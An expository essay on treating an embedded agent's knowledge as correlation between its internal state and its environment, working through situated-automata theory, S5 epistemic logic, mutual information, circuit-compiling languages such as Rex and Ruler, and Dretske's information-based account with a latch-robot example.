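# Knowledge as correlation between an embedded agent and its environment

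## The question and the terms it needs

Several theories in philosophy, computer science and robotics hold that an agent knows a fact when its internal state is suitably correlated with that fact, whether or not the agent stores a sentence stating it. Suppose a robot has a sensor pointed at a door and one bit of memory. At every tick of a clock, its circuit writes a 1 if the sensor reading is "open" and a 0 if it is "closed". The memory component, which engineers call a latch, holds that value until the next tick. Now suppose the door is open, the latch stands at 1, and an observer says that the robot knows the door is open. If the remark is true, what makes it true?

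### Stored sentences and correlated states

One answer is that the robot knows because it has stored a sentence to that effect. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, called this the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach and took it to be the standard view in artificial intelligence at the time. On this approach, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of a formal language whose symbols have fixed meanings, or if that sentence follows from other encoded sentences by the rules of a suitable logic. The robot might store a data structure such as open(door). Konolige (1980), in *A First-Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action for a Multiagent Planning System*, took this approach, identifying an agent's beliefs with formulas of a logical language. After Rosenschein's criticism, Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, still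 defended the general view, modeling the mind as a symbol system that converts stimuli into symbol structures in memory and acts on them.

On the rival answer, the robot can know the door is open without storing any sentence. It knows because its latch is correlated with the door. Across the different ways things could have turned out, the latch is at 1 when the door is open and at 0 when it is closed. Rosenschein called this the situated-automata approach. The theorist still uses logic to describe how machine and environment are related, but the machine itself need not contain any. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, drew the same contrast between a fact that a machine encodes as a formula and a fact with which its state is correlated. Under their *situated-automata theory*, roughly, a machine knows whatever holds in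 every environment state compatible with its internal state. The theory belongs to a wider family of *process-based accounts*, which define what an agent knows by how its states are linked to the environment rather than by which sentences it stores.

The two answers can apply to the same hardware. Someone who believes in stored sentences could treat the latch as a language in which 1 means "the door is open" and 0 means "the door is closed". Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, similarly allow an agent's own signals to form a language in which each signal means exactly the condition with which it is correlated. The two answers differ on the basis for attributing knowledge to the robot. If someone unplugs the sensor while the latch is at 1, the bit still encodes "the door is open" under the interpretation that somebody gave it. On a process-based account,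 the robot no longer knows that the door is open, even though its memory hasn't changed, because the latch would now stay at 1 whatever happened to the door.

The difference is easier to see with facts that no sensor detects directly. In the survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, Wooldridge (1994) quotes an example of Kaelbling's. A programmer specifies that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer also asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. A compiler turns these specifications into a circuit with that property. The circuit contains no sentence about rain and performs no inference, because all the reasoning took place at design time. When the circuit runs, its output bit correlates with the state of the ground.

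A large part of the motive for treating knowledge as correlation was the computation that symbolic reasoning requires. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling 1990), a report to the US Air Force, includes a 1989 paper by Rosenschein on the difficulty of building fast robots as symbolic reasoners. A robot often lacks the time to derive its conclusions from a database of premises and keep the database consistent with a changing world, but a circuit that updates a few bits at each tick can keep up. Kaelbling (1993), in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, argued that symbolic representations are in many cases inefficient and hard to keep correct, but that in other cases a designer should prefer them.

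If knowledge doesn't require a stored sentence, the latch robot may know that the door is open without being able to tell anyone. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) point out in *What Can Machines Know?* that knowledge in the situated-automata sense is "external", meaning that a component of a system cannot answer questions based on what it knows in this sense. A designer uses the notion to reason about the system from outside.

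### Agents inside their environments

The robot is an *embedded agent*, meaning it is a physical part of the environment it senses and acts on. Two groups of researchers popularized the phrase about thirty years apart, with different emphases.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe embedded agents as computer systems that monitor changing conditions through sensors and act on their surroundings to pursue goals. They model the agent and its environment as interacting automata. An automaton is a device that is in some state at each moment and moves to its next state by a fixed rule. The agent and the environment each have a local state, which varies with the signals from the other. In the latch example, the environment's state includes the position of the door, the signal is the sensor reading, and the agent's state is the bit.

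*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a recent definition of the same general shape. Write X for the set of possible inputs, Y for the possible outputs and Θ for the possible internal states, all of them parts of the environment's own state space. An embedded automaton then has two functions:

- an update function u : X × Θ → Θ, which takes the current input and internal state to the next internal state;
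- an output function π : X × Θ → Y, which takes the current input and internal state to an action.

For the robot, Θ is {0, 1} and u(x, θ) = x, since the new bit is a copy of the latest reading. "Internal state" will mean the agent's configuration at a given moment, including its memory. Strictly, the robot's internal state also includes its battery charge and the angle of its wheels, but only the latch matters here. The paper adds that the finite size of the internal state space limits the automaton's capacity, and therefore the behaviour it can produce. Because the latch has two states, the robot's memory can sort situations into only two classes.

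In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) come to the subject from theories of rational choice, which they find unsatisfactory. They contrast two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, receiving pixels and pressing buttons, and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy acts in the real world, which contains her. Agents like Emmy lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them. Standard theory mostly describes agents like Alexei. Its best-known idealisation, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist in any environment it considers.

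By this standard, Kaelbling and Rosenschein's model only partly embeds the agent, because it draws a clean line between two automata and lets fixed signals cross it. This separation is harmless for many purposes, and most of the theories of knowledge considered below make it too. Like Emmy, the latch robot is smaller than its world and made of the same kind of stuff, but it doesn't think about itself.

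An agent inside the world has no guarantee that its states match the world. An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it or, if uncertain, a complete list of the ways it might be. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent can do neither, at least in any straightforward way. A fully detailed model of the environment would have to include the agent, and therefore a self-model as big as the whole agent. As they put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head". They allow a sort of exception, in which an agent knows the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, and in that sense has the right model, but can work out their consequences only very approximately.

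A model can also alter what it models. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route. The latch robot could face the same problem. If someone rigs the door to close whenever the latch goes to 1 and open whenever it goes to 0, neither setting will stay correct.

Ordinary physical faults can stop a stored bit from matching what it should record, even when nobody intends them to. MacKay (2003), in the textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, treats a disk drive as a communication channel from an earlier time to a later time in the same place. He notes that the writing head may fail to set the patch of magnetic material, the patch may flip by itself, or noise may spoil the reading. A latch can fail in similar ways, and its sensor may also be faulty.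 If the latch's bit still correlates with the state of the door, that correlation needs an explanation.

### Runs and correlation

A single glance at the robot cannot establish that its latch goes with the door. The relation holds across many possible histories, so the theory needs a way to talk about them. Fagin and colleagues supply one. A *global state* consists of the state of the environment together with the local state of each component. A *run* is a complete description of one way in which the whole could evolve over time, so it gives a global state for each moment. They then identify a system with the set of its runs. (For simplicity they hold the environment fixed within a run. Doors move, so the runs here let the environment change.)

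| | Tick 0 | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, in both runs | open | open | closed | closed |
| Working latch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latch jammed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ticks 0 and 1, comparing the latch with the door doesn't show whether the latch is working or jammed. A working latch and a jammed one differ in their state when the door is closed, whether at tick 2 of this run or in another run.

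Someone has to decide which runs are possible. Rosenschein's 1989 paper starts from every assignment of values to places and times and keeps only those consistent with the laws or constraints under which the system operates. If the designer can rule out a jammed latch, for example, a 1 in the memory is compatible with fewer states of the world.

*Correlation* here means any dependence between internal state and environment across the possible runs. It ranges from strict covariation, where the latch always matches the door, to a dependence so weak that an open door makes a 1 only slightly more likely. Statisticians often use the word more narrowly, for a linear relation between two quantities, and MacKay renamed a chapter of his textbook "Dependent Random Variables" because the earlier title, with "Correlated", was "sloppy". The broader sense is still common in discussions of knowledge, and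 it is harmless once defined.

### Measuring a correlation in bits

Information theory measures how strong such a dependence is. The measure requires probabilities, so we assume each combination of door position and latch value has some probability of occurring at a moment picked at random from the possible runs.

The *entropy* of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value. For a door D with positions d it is

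H(D) = Σ p(d) log₂ (1/p(d)),

and the unit is the bit. If the door is open half the time, each position contributes ½ × log₂ 2 = ½, and the entropy is 1 bit, the most that a two-valued variable can have. A door that is always open has an entropy of zero, since there is nothing to be uncertain about.

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The Scholarpedia article *Mutual information* defines it by comparing the joint probabilities with those that the two variables would have if they were independent. For the door and the latch L,

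I(D; L) = Σ p(d, l) log₂ [ p(d, l) / (p(d) p(l)) ].

It is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

Now let the door be open half the time, and let the latch be right 90% of the time whichever position the door is in. The latch then stands at 1 half the time too. Door and latch agree in two ways (open with 1, closed with 0), each with probability 0.45, and disagree in two ways, each with probability 0.05. Independence would give all four combinations a probability of 0.25. So

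I(D; L) = 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits.

Calculating how much the latch reduces uncertainty about the door gives the same figure. Before anyone looks at the latch, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards there is a 10% chance that the latch is wrong, which leaves an entropy of 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits. The reduction is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

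MacKay's textbook gives the same figure, 0.53, as the capacity of a channel that flips one bit in ten. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes on entropies and mutual information define a channel's capacity as the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can achieve. An even split achieves that maximum for this kind of channel, so the two figures match. If the door were not open exactly half the time, the same latch would carry less information about it.

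It may seem strange that a latch that is right nine times in ten delivers barely half a bit. The reason is that its errors come unmarked. Anyone relying on the latch must discount every reading a little, the good ones included. Some other latches, facing the same door, show how far mutual information can come apart from being right:

| Latch | How often right | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 1 bit |
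| Errs one time in a hundred | 99% | 0.92 bits |
| Errs one time in ten | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Jammed at 1 | 50% | 0 bits |
| Wired backwards | 0% | 1 bit |

The jammed latch is right half the time but carries no information about the door's position. If 1 is supposed to mean "open", the latch wired backwards is always wrong, yet it carries as much information as a perfect latch, because anyone who knew about the wiring could work out the door's position from it every time. Mutual information measures how closely two things are related, regardless of what either is supposed to mean.

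### What knowledge is, and why the match holds

It is easy to confuse two questions about the robot: what it means for the latch's being at 1 to be knowledge that the door is open, and why the latch's state is correlated with the door's.

An answer to "What is knowledge?" would be a definition or a criterion. It might require a stored sentence, a latch that matches the door in every possible run, or a high enough probability that the door is open given that the latch is at 1. Someone could apply any of these criteria to a complete list of the runs, with their probabilities and a description of the robot's memory, without asking how the robot came to be that way.

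The reason the latch matches the door depends on mechanism and history. The sensor may set the latch according to the door's state. But an engineer could also build a robot in which the latch drives a motor, so that the door opens because the bit has gone to 1. Or a timer in the building could operate both, with no signal passing between them. All three arrangements could produce the same joint probabilities and so the same 0.53 bits. Exchanging D and L also leaves the formula's value unchanged, so the value doesn't indicate which one drives the other.

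Rosenschein's 1989 paper separates two tasks along similar lines. In analysis, someone works out what information the states of a given machine encode in a given environment. In design, someone starts from the information the states should encode and looks for circuitry that will make them encode it. If a machine was designed this way, the engineer's work at least partly explains why its states match the world. But animals had no engineer, and a robot that learns may end up with internal states that its engineer never planned. In these cases the explanation has to come from something else, such as causal contact with the environment, control over it, selection or learning, and it is not obvious that a definition of knowledge supplies one.

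## Knowledge as what a machine's state rules out

Suppose an observer can read the robot's latch but cannot see the door, and has a complete list of the situations that could arise. If the latch is at 1, the observer crosses off every situation in which it would be at 0. Under situated-automata theory, the robot knows exactly the facts that hold in all the remaining situations.

### The definition

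Fagin and colleagues state this in terms of global states. A component knows a fact φ in a global state s if φ is true in every possible global state in which the component has the same local state as it has in s. A global state is possible if it occurs at some time in some run. Write K for "the component knows that" and (r, m) for time m in run r. Then

Kφ holds at (r, m) exactly when φ holds at every (r′, m′) where the component has the same local state as at (r, m).

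Kaelbling and Rosenschein apply the same test to a single variable inside a machine, and speak of the variable "carrying the information that p" where Fagin and colleagues speak of knowledge. Rosenschein's 1989 paper turns the test into a set. Let w be a possible history, t a time, and w(a, t) the value at that time of some location a in the machine. The information in the value v is

M(v) = {(w, t) : w(a, t) = v},

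the set of all history-and-time pairs at which the location has that value. The location carries the information that p if p holds at every pair in the set. M(v) is therefore the strongest proposition that the value supports, and everything else the location "knows" is a weakening of it.

The comparison covers different times as well as different runs. In the run tabulated earlier, the latch read 1 at both tick 0 and tick 1, so the robot doesn't know which tick it is. Fagin and colleagues call a system synchronous if every component's local state includes the reading of a global clock. Components of such a system always know the time, but they need memory that can hold ever larger numbers.

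Suppose the room also has a lamp, and the robot has no sensor for it. If the latch works and the lamp is independent of the door, there are four possible global states, ignoring the time.

| State | Door | Lamp | Latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | on | 1 |
| B | open | off | 1 |
| C | closed | on | 0 |
| D | closed | off | 0 |

Suppose the actual state is A. The latch is at 1 only in A and B. The door is open in both, so the robot knows that the door is open. The lamp is on in A but off in B, so the robot doesn't know that the lamp is on. The same reasoning applied to C and D shows that the robot knows the door is closed whenever it is closed, but never knows whether the lamp is on.

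The machine does know some facts that mention the lamp. In state A it knows that the door is open or the lamp is on, because that is true in B as well. It knows endlessly many other facts of this sort. Rosenschein points out that infinitely many formulas generally follow from one finite value, which causes no trouble because the machine doesn't have to represent them separately.

A change elsewhere in the system can add to the information the latch carries. Suppose the designer wires the robot to keep the lamp on whenever the latch is at 1. This rules out state B and leaves A as the only state with the latch at 1, so when the latch is at 1 the robot knows that the lamp is on, even without a lamp sensor. Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out more generally that the information in a signal is relative to the constraints on the rest of the system, including constraints on what the agent itself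 will do. The same bit therefore carries more information as the designer settles more of the robot's behaviour.

### A latch that might stick

Knowledge can vanish just as easily, for example if we add a fifth possible state, E, in which the door is closed, the lamp is off, and the latch has stuck at 1.

Suppose again that the actual state is A, where the door is open and the latch has been set to 1 through the sensor, as usual. The states with the latch at 1 are now A, B and E, and in E the door is closed. So the robot doesn't know in A or in B that the door is open. In both states the hardware is doing what it did before, and the robot has lost its knowledge only because E could have happened, even though it didn't.

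When the latch is at 1, the robot still knows that if the lamp is on, the door is open, because the only state with a closed door and the latch at 1 has the lamp off. When the latch is at 0, the robot still knows that the door is closed, because this latch never sticks at 0.

This standard is severe because any physical component could fail, and if every conceivable failure counts as possible, no machine will know anything through its sensors. In practice the designer decides which failures count, and may stipulate that latches don't stick. "The robot knows the door is open" then means that if the latch doesn't stick, a 1 guarantees an open door. That is useful to an engineer, who wants to find out what follows from the design assumptions. But two engineers could agree about everything happening in the room and still disagree about what the robot knows, because only one of them allows for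 sticking.

The definition cannot describe E as a state in which the robot mistakenly believes the door is open. If E is possible, a latch value of 1 doesn't give the robot knowledge that the door is open in any state, and if E is impossible, the mistake never happens. The robot can never know something false, because what it knows must be true in every possible state with the same latch value, and the actual state is always one of these. Most philosophers would welcome that result for knowledge, but agents do make mistakes, so the theory needs a separate account of false belief.

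A designer could supply that account by stipulating what each value is supposed to mean. Rosenschein does something like this for the purposes of construction, giving a machine location an "informational data type" that includes a function from values to the conditions they are intended to indicate. If a 1 is meant to indicate an open door, the latch is in error in state E. But the error is relative to someone's stipulation, which isn't a correlation between the latch and the door.

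Another way is to divide the possible states into normal and abnormal ones, and to say that the robot believes whatever holds in all the normal states with its current latch value. If A to D are the normal states, then in E the robot falsely believes that the door is open. This approach needs a criterion for which states are normal. Frequency won't work in general, since a badly made latch may stick more often than it works.

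### Why this kind of knowledge obeys S5

Logicians study reasoning about knowledge by adding an operator such as K to ordinary logic and asking which principles it should satisfy. One well-known set of answers is the modal logic S5. Besides ordinary logic it has four principles:

- truth: if Kφ, then φ;
- closure under consequence: if Kφ and K(φ → ψ), then Kψ;
- positive introspection: if Kφ, then KKφ;
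- negative introspection: if not Kφ, then K(not Kφ).

It also has a rule that if φ is a theorem, then so is Kφ.

All of this follows from the definition, mostly because "has the same local state as" is an equivalence relation. Every global state has the same local state as itself. If s has the same local state as t, then t has the same local state as s. If s has the same local state as t, and t has the same local state as u, then s has the same local state as u. The relation therefore divides the possible states into cells, with two states in the same cell exactly when they have the same local state. With a working latch, the cells are {A, B} and {C, D}. The robot knows φ when φ holds in every state of the cell that contains the actual state.

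Truth holds because the actual state belongs to its own cell. Closure holds because if φ and φ → ψ are both true at every state in the cell, then so is ψ. This argument would work even if the relation weren't an equivalence. The rule about theorems holds because a theorem is true at every state of every cell.

For positive introspection, suppose the robot knows φ in state s. Then φ holds in every state in the same cell as s, so the robot knows φ in each of those states too. Since "the robot knows φ" holds throughout the cell, the robot knows in s that it knows φ.

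Negative introspection works in the same way. Suppose the robot doesn't know φ in s. Then φ is false at some state u in the cell containing s. Every state t in that cell shares it with u, so the robot doesn't know φ in t either. Since this is true throughout the cell, the robot knows in s that it doesn't know φ.

Fagin and colleagues report that philosophers have argued that S5 is wrong for human knowledge. Closure seems to require perfect reasoners who know every consequence of what they know, and negative introspection seems to require people to be aware of everything they don't know. Fagin and colleagues reply that the principles are uncontroversial for the designer's external notion of knowledge. For example, in state A the latch robot knows that it doesn't know whether the lamp is on. This means only that the robot lacks knowledge about the lamp in every possible state with the latch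 at 1. The robot has one bit of memory, and no part of it monitors any other part. Likewise, closure applies regardless of how much computation the robot would need to draw a conclusion.

The derivation also works however bad the latch is. If the latch can stick, the cells are {A, B, E} and {C, D}, and S5 still holds. In state A the robot now doesn't know that the door is open, but it knows that it doesn't know. S5 holds even if the latch is permanently jammed at 1, which puts all the possible states into one cell, so a machine can satisfy every principle of the logic and still have no useful connection to its surroundings.

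### Gates and delays as agents

So far the definition has applied to the robot as a whole. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, extended it to machines with many parts. They treated each component of a digital circuit as an agent, down to individual gates and delays, and reasoned about the flow of information between components. S5 holds for each of these agents, even though none of them stores a formula.

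If the robot also has a lamp sensor, wire a can be at 1 exactly when the door is open, and wire b at 1 exactly when the lamp is on. Both wires feed an AND gate, whose output c is at 1 exactly when both inputs are. When c is at 1, the only compatible state is an open door and a lit lamp, so c carries both facts. When c is at 0, the other three combinations are compatible with it, so c carries only the information that the door is closed or the lamp is off, even though wires a and b together determine which of the three holds.

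Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe this loss as a kind of forgetting. If one input value is correlated with p, another is correlated with q, and a component maps both to the same output, then that output is correlated only with "p or q". Functions generally map different inputs to the same output, so information usually becomes less specific as it passes through a circuit. No component downstream of c can recover the door's position from c alone.

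A delay is a component that outputs, at each tick, the value its input had one tick earlier. If a delay is connected to the robot's latch, then after the first tick it carries the information whether the door was open or closed one tick earlier. It carries no information about the door's present position unless some law of the environment links the past position to the present one, for instance if the door takes several ticks to move.

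Now consider the latch and the delay together. If the latch is at 0 and the delay is at 1, the door is closed and was open a tick ago, so it has just closed. Neither component carries that fact alone. Fagin and colleagues call what a group could work out by pooling everything its members know *implicit knowledge*, and they define it by a similar comparison: the group implicitly knows φ if φ holds in every possible state in which all its members have the same local states as they have now. Rosenschein's 1989 paper gives the corresponding rule for two locations in a machine:

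M([u, v]) = M(u) ∩ M(v).

The information in a pair of values is the intersection of the information in each. Adding a second value can shrink the set of compatible states but never enlarge it, so the whole machine knows everything that any of its parts knows. Rosenschein calls this spatial monotonicity. It lets an engineer build and check the parts of a machine separately, then join them without losing any of the guarantees.

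The property depends on knowledge being all or nothing. Take the earlier latch that errs one time in ten about a door that is open half the time. When the latch is at 1, the probability that the door is open is 90%. Now add a second latch that is right 99% of the time, with errors independent of the first one's, and suppose it is at 0. The odds that the door is open are then 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, so the probability falls to about 8%. A proposition can therefore be highly likely given the state of one part of the machine but unlikely given the state of the whole. Rosenschein and Kaelbling report that Rosenschein and Michal Irani met this difficulty when they worked out a probabilistic version of the theory. Rosenschein and Irani had the designer assert bounds on the probabilities of certain propositions given only partial information about the agent's state, and they built a prototype design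 tool on that basis.

### Compiling a description of the world into a circuit

Analysing gates one at a time is impractical for a whole robot. The 1986 paper introduced Rex, a programming language for constructing circuits whose informational properties a designer can prove. *Rex Programmer's Manual* (Kaelbling and Wilson, 1988) describes Rex as a set of Lisp functions that define primitive machines, together with methods for building complex machines from simpler ones. The programmer can use the full recursive power of Lisp during compilation, but the result is a fixed circuit of gates and delays that produces an output on every cycle. Kaelbling (1987) noted in *Rex* that because the model of computation is a circuit, the programs adapt easily to parallel hardware and could serve as designs for custom chips. Researchers at SRI International used Rex to program a mobile robot, which updated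 its state many times a second.

With Rex, the programmer still had to work out which circuit would carry the desired information. Two later languages, Ruler and Gapps, automated much of that work. Ruler handles perception, which keeps the agent's internal state up to date, and Gapps handles action.

Ruler is the compiler behind the earlier example of rain and wet ground. The construction, which Rosenschein set out in the 1989 paper, needs four ingredients. There is a meaning for each input value and each intended value of the internal state. There is a description of how the world starts. There is a function S that takes any condition to the strongest condition that must hold one tick later. Finally, a representation function R takes a condition to a value the machine can store. R may lose information but may never add any: the stored value's meaning has to follow from the condition it represents.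 The machine's initial value is R applied to the description of the starting world, and its next value, given input u and present state v, is

f(u, v) = R(S(M_in(u) ∩ M(v))).

Together, the meanings of the input and the present state imply what must be true one tick later, and the machine stores a value that represents it.

The wet-ground example comes out as follows. Let the state be one bit, g, where 1 means that the ground is wet and 0 means nothing at all. One input, i, is on only if it is raining. Another, n, is on only if the sun isn't out, in which case wet ground will still be wet at the next tick. Rain always makes the ground wet. The rule for the next value of g is then

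(i or g) and n,

which takes an OR gate, an AND gate and a delay. At the start g is 0, which can't be wrong because it means nothing. Suppose that g is right at some tick, and that the rule sets it to 1 for the next. Then either i or g was on, so the ground was wet. And n was on, so the ground has stayed wet. The new 1 is right as well, and by induction g is right at every tick.

Rosenschein's general proof has the same two steps. It assumes that the inputs are veridical, meaning that what they are supposed to indicate is true. If somebody wedges the rain sensor on, i no longer means what the designer said it means, and the proof guarantees nothing about g. Once the sensors have supplied a match between machine and world, the construction preserves it from tick to tick.

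R explains how a small memory can hold part of a large body of information. In one of Rosenschein's examples, a location has two fields, a "valid bit" and a number, and the bit determines whether the number means anything. The pair [1, 14] represents the fact that Fred is at least 14 years old, while [0, 14] represents nothing. If two derivations yield lower bounds of 14 and 16, the circuit keeps the larger. A background rule that 18-year-olds can vote becomes a comparison with the number 18, and the finished machine does not contain the rule itself.

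To find these circuits, Ruler searches for proofs about what will be true next, using rules in a restricted language that resembles Prolog. The search happens before the robot runs, so it can take as long as needed. If the programmer stops it early, the circuit is still correct but may carry less information. A circuit two gates deep can compute any Boolean function, so constant-time updating is always possible in principle, but in the worst case the number of gates grows exponentially. Rosenschein reported that the prototype handled several small examples that involved tracking objects.

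Gapps determines how the robot acts on the output of the perception circuit. In *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988), the programmer writes a top-level goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. For example, to be at a place, the robot should turn towards the place if it isn't facing it, and otherwise move towards it. The Gapps compiler applies the rules until it reaches settings for the wheels, the speech output and so on, each paired with a condition that the perception circuit can test. The finished circuit outputs the action paired with the first true condition.

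Kaelbling proved the compiler correct, meaning that every action it selects "leads to" the goal. When the goal is to bring something about, this requires only that the action be consistent with the goal eventually being true. Kaelbling conceded that this requirement may seem too weak, but said there seemed to be no good domain-independent way to define progress towards a goal. The guarantee for action is weaker than the one for information, where a set bit strictly implies the condition it represents.

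Kaelbling and Rosenschein later defined goals themselves in terms of information. They posit one fixed ultimate goal, N, which they call Nirvana, and say that a variable has the goal p if it carries the information that p implies N. The ordinary pattern of adopting subgoals then follows from closure. If the agent has the goal q and carries the information that p implies q, it also carries the information that p implies N, so p is a goal as well. Oddly, an impossible condition is always a goal under this definition, because a contradiction implies anything, but they set such trivial goals aside.

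In 1994, Wooldridge's survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* described the theoretical limits of this kind of compilation as not yet well understood. It compared the approach with the hard problem of automatically synthesizing programs from temporal logic specifications.

### Combinations of knowledge that a system cannot reach

Every system of the kind described so far obeys S5, but S5 may not capture every truth about knowledge in such systems. A logic is *sound* for a class of systems if everything it proves is true in all of them, and *complete* if it proves everything that is true in all of them. Fagin and colleagues showed that S5 is always sound but, under some natural assumptions, not complete. Under those assumptions, some combinations of knowledge and ignorance are consistent with S5 but can never arise.

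In their example, two robots, Alice and Bob, observe the weather in San Francisco and then exchange honest messages. The only relevant fact about the environment is whether it is raining. Could the following be true of Alice?

- Alice doesn't know whether it is raining.
- Alice knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob doesn't know that it is dry.

A system with three possible global states shows that S5 permits this. Alice's local state is a or a′, and Bob's is b or b′.

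| State | Weather | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | a | b |
| 2 | dry | a | b′ |
| 3 | rain | a′ | b′ |

Suppose Alice is in local state a. She can't tell state 1 from state 2, so she doesn't know whether it is raining. In state 1 it is raining, and Bob knows this because his local state, b, occurs only there. In state 2 it is dry, but Bob doesn't know this because his local state, b′, also occurs in state 3, where it is raining. Both parts of the description therefore hold.

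Fagin and colleagues argue informally that Alice and Bob could never get into this position. Suppose it is dry. Then neither robot knows it. If Bob now sends Alice the message "I don't know that it is raining," she can rule out the case in which it is raining and Bob knows it, so she concludes that it is dry. But two robots can't discover that it is dry merely by talking if neither knew anything about it beforehand, so it must be raining. The argument applies in every state in which Alice has the same information, so she knows that it is raining, which contradicts the assumption that she doesn't.

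They then describe three situations in which Alice does get into the supposedly impossible position.

In one of them, the fact is that the communication line is up. Alice sends Bob the message "Hello", and it arrives. Bob now knows that the line is up. Alice doesn't, since she can't tell whether the message got through. But she knows that if the line is up, Bob knows it, and that if it is down, Bob can't tell, because for all he knows she never sent anything. This is the forbidden pattern. The informal argument fails because it requires Bob to send a message, which he couldn't do if the line were down. The argument relies on the unstated assumption that the fact doesn't affect what the system can do next. A fact about the weather could also violate that assumption, if a thunderstorm can interrupt communication.

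Suppose next that Bob has a separate, perfectly reliable line to Alice, and that the fact in question is whether the line from Alice to Bob is up. Alice sends "Hello" and it arrives, as before, but this time Bob could reply whether or not her line to him was up. The principle that now fails is that two robots can't learn by communicating what they had no knowledge of, even jointly, beforehand. Sending a message here is also a way of observing the environment, so when "Hello" arrives, Bob learns that the line is up, although neither robot had any information about it until then.

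The remaining situation involves forgetting. Alice knows that if Bob learns that it is raining, he will remember it, but if he learns that it is dry, he may forget. Bob tells her that he knows whether it is raining, and later tells her that he doesn't know that it is dry. Either it is raining and Bob still knows it, or it is dry and he has forgotten. Alice can't tell which, and she is in the forbidden position again.

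The formal result identifies the assumptions that exclude it. Knowledge must be *cumulative*, which means that a component's local state always determines the whole sequence of local states it has been through. Transitions must be independent of the environment, so that the same initial local states allow the same subsequent sequences whatever the weather. And the environment must determine the possible initial states, with each robot making its first observation independently of the other. Under these assumptions every attainable state of knowledge satisfies what Fagin and colleagues call the *pasting condition*. Applied to the table, it works like this. Rain is compatible with Alice's being in a, as state 1 shows. Rain is also compatible with Bob's being in b′, as state 3 shows. Since a and b′ occur together in state 2, there must be a further possible state:

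| State | Weather | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | rain | a | b′ |

In state 4 it is raining but Bob doesn't know it, because b′ also occurs in state 2, where it isn't raining. Alice is in a in state 4, so she can no longer rule out that it is raining without Bob knowing it, and the second part of the description of her is now false.

The pasting condition yields a new axiom: if the robots' pooled information rules out some state of the environment, then at least one of them can rule it out alone. The original three-state table violates this axiom because, in state 2, a and b′ together rule out rain but neither does alone. Adding the axiom to S5, with S5's principles extended to pooled knowledge, gives a complete logic for systems that meet all three assumptions. If any one assumption is dropped and the other two are kept, every state of knowledge that S5 permits occurs in some system,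 so S5 is complete again.

The latch robot falls outside the special case because its local state doesn't determine its past. Its latch is at 0 both when the door has just closed and when the door has been closed from the beginning. The same is true of finite machines in general, since storing an unlimited history takes unlimited memory, although bounded memory is enough for a short interaction. The circuits that Rex produces have a fixed number of delays, so over a long enough run they will usually lose some information about their past.

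Other assumptions restrict knowledge in ways that are harder to detect. In some distributed computer systems, the "environment" is just the initial settings of variables inside the processes. If the processes never forget, their combined local states always determine the environment, so their pooled knowledge includes every truth expressible in the logic. This rules out many states of knowledge that S5 allows. But Fagin and colleagues proved that S5 remains complete for these systems when the language can express only what individual processes know. The restriction becomes detectable only when the language has a symbol for pooled knowledge.

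## Information in degrees, and facts that never vary

Under situated-automata theory, a latch that might stick at 1 never gives the robot knowledge that the door is open, however rarely latches stick. The theory asks only which states are possible, so a one-in-a-million failure counts as much as a common one. An obvious remedy is to attach probabilities to the states. The philosopher Fred Dretske did so in the book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), but set the standard nearly as high. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restated the central definition. A signal r carries the information that p if

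P(p | r, k) = 1 and P(p | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For example, a chess player learns that a knight is not on a certain square. If the player already knows that the knight could have moved to only one other free square, the same signal carries the information that it is there.

If the latch never errs and the door is open half the time, a 1 raises the probability that the door is open from ½ to 1, so it carries the information that the door is open. If there are finitely many possible states, each with positive probability, the first half of the definition is equivalent to Rosenschein's test that p be true in every possible state compatible with the signal. Rosenschein has no counterpart to the second half.

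Mentioning k looks circular because the theory goes on to define knowledge in terms of information. Dretske answered that the receiver got k from earlier signals and could trace it back to information that required no prior knowledge. Scarantino remarks in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that nobody seems to have worked this out in detail.

Dretske also required the probabilities to reflect a lawful dependence. A thermometer carries information about its own room because it would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F, but it carries none about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm. According to Scarantino, Dretske relaxed this requirement in 1988, requiring only that some condition, lawful or not, explain why the correlation persists. The definition does not specify what that condition is.

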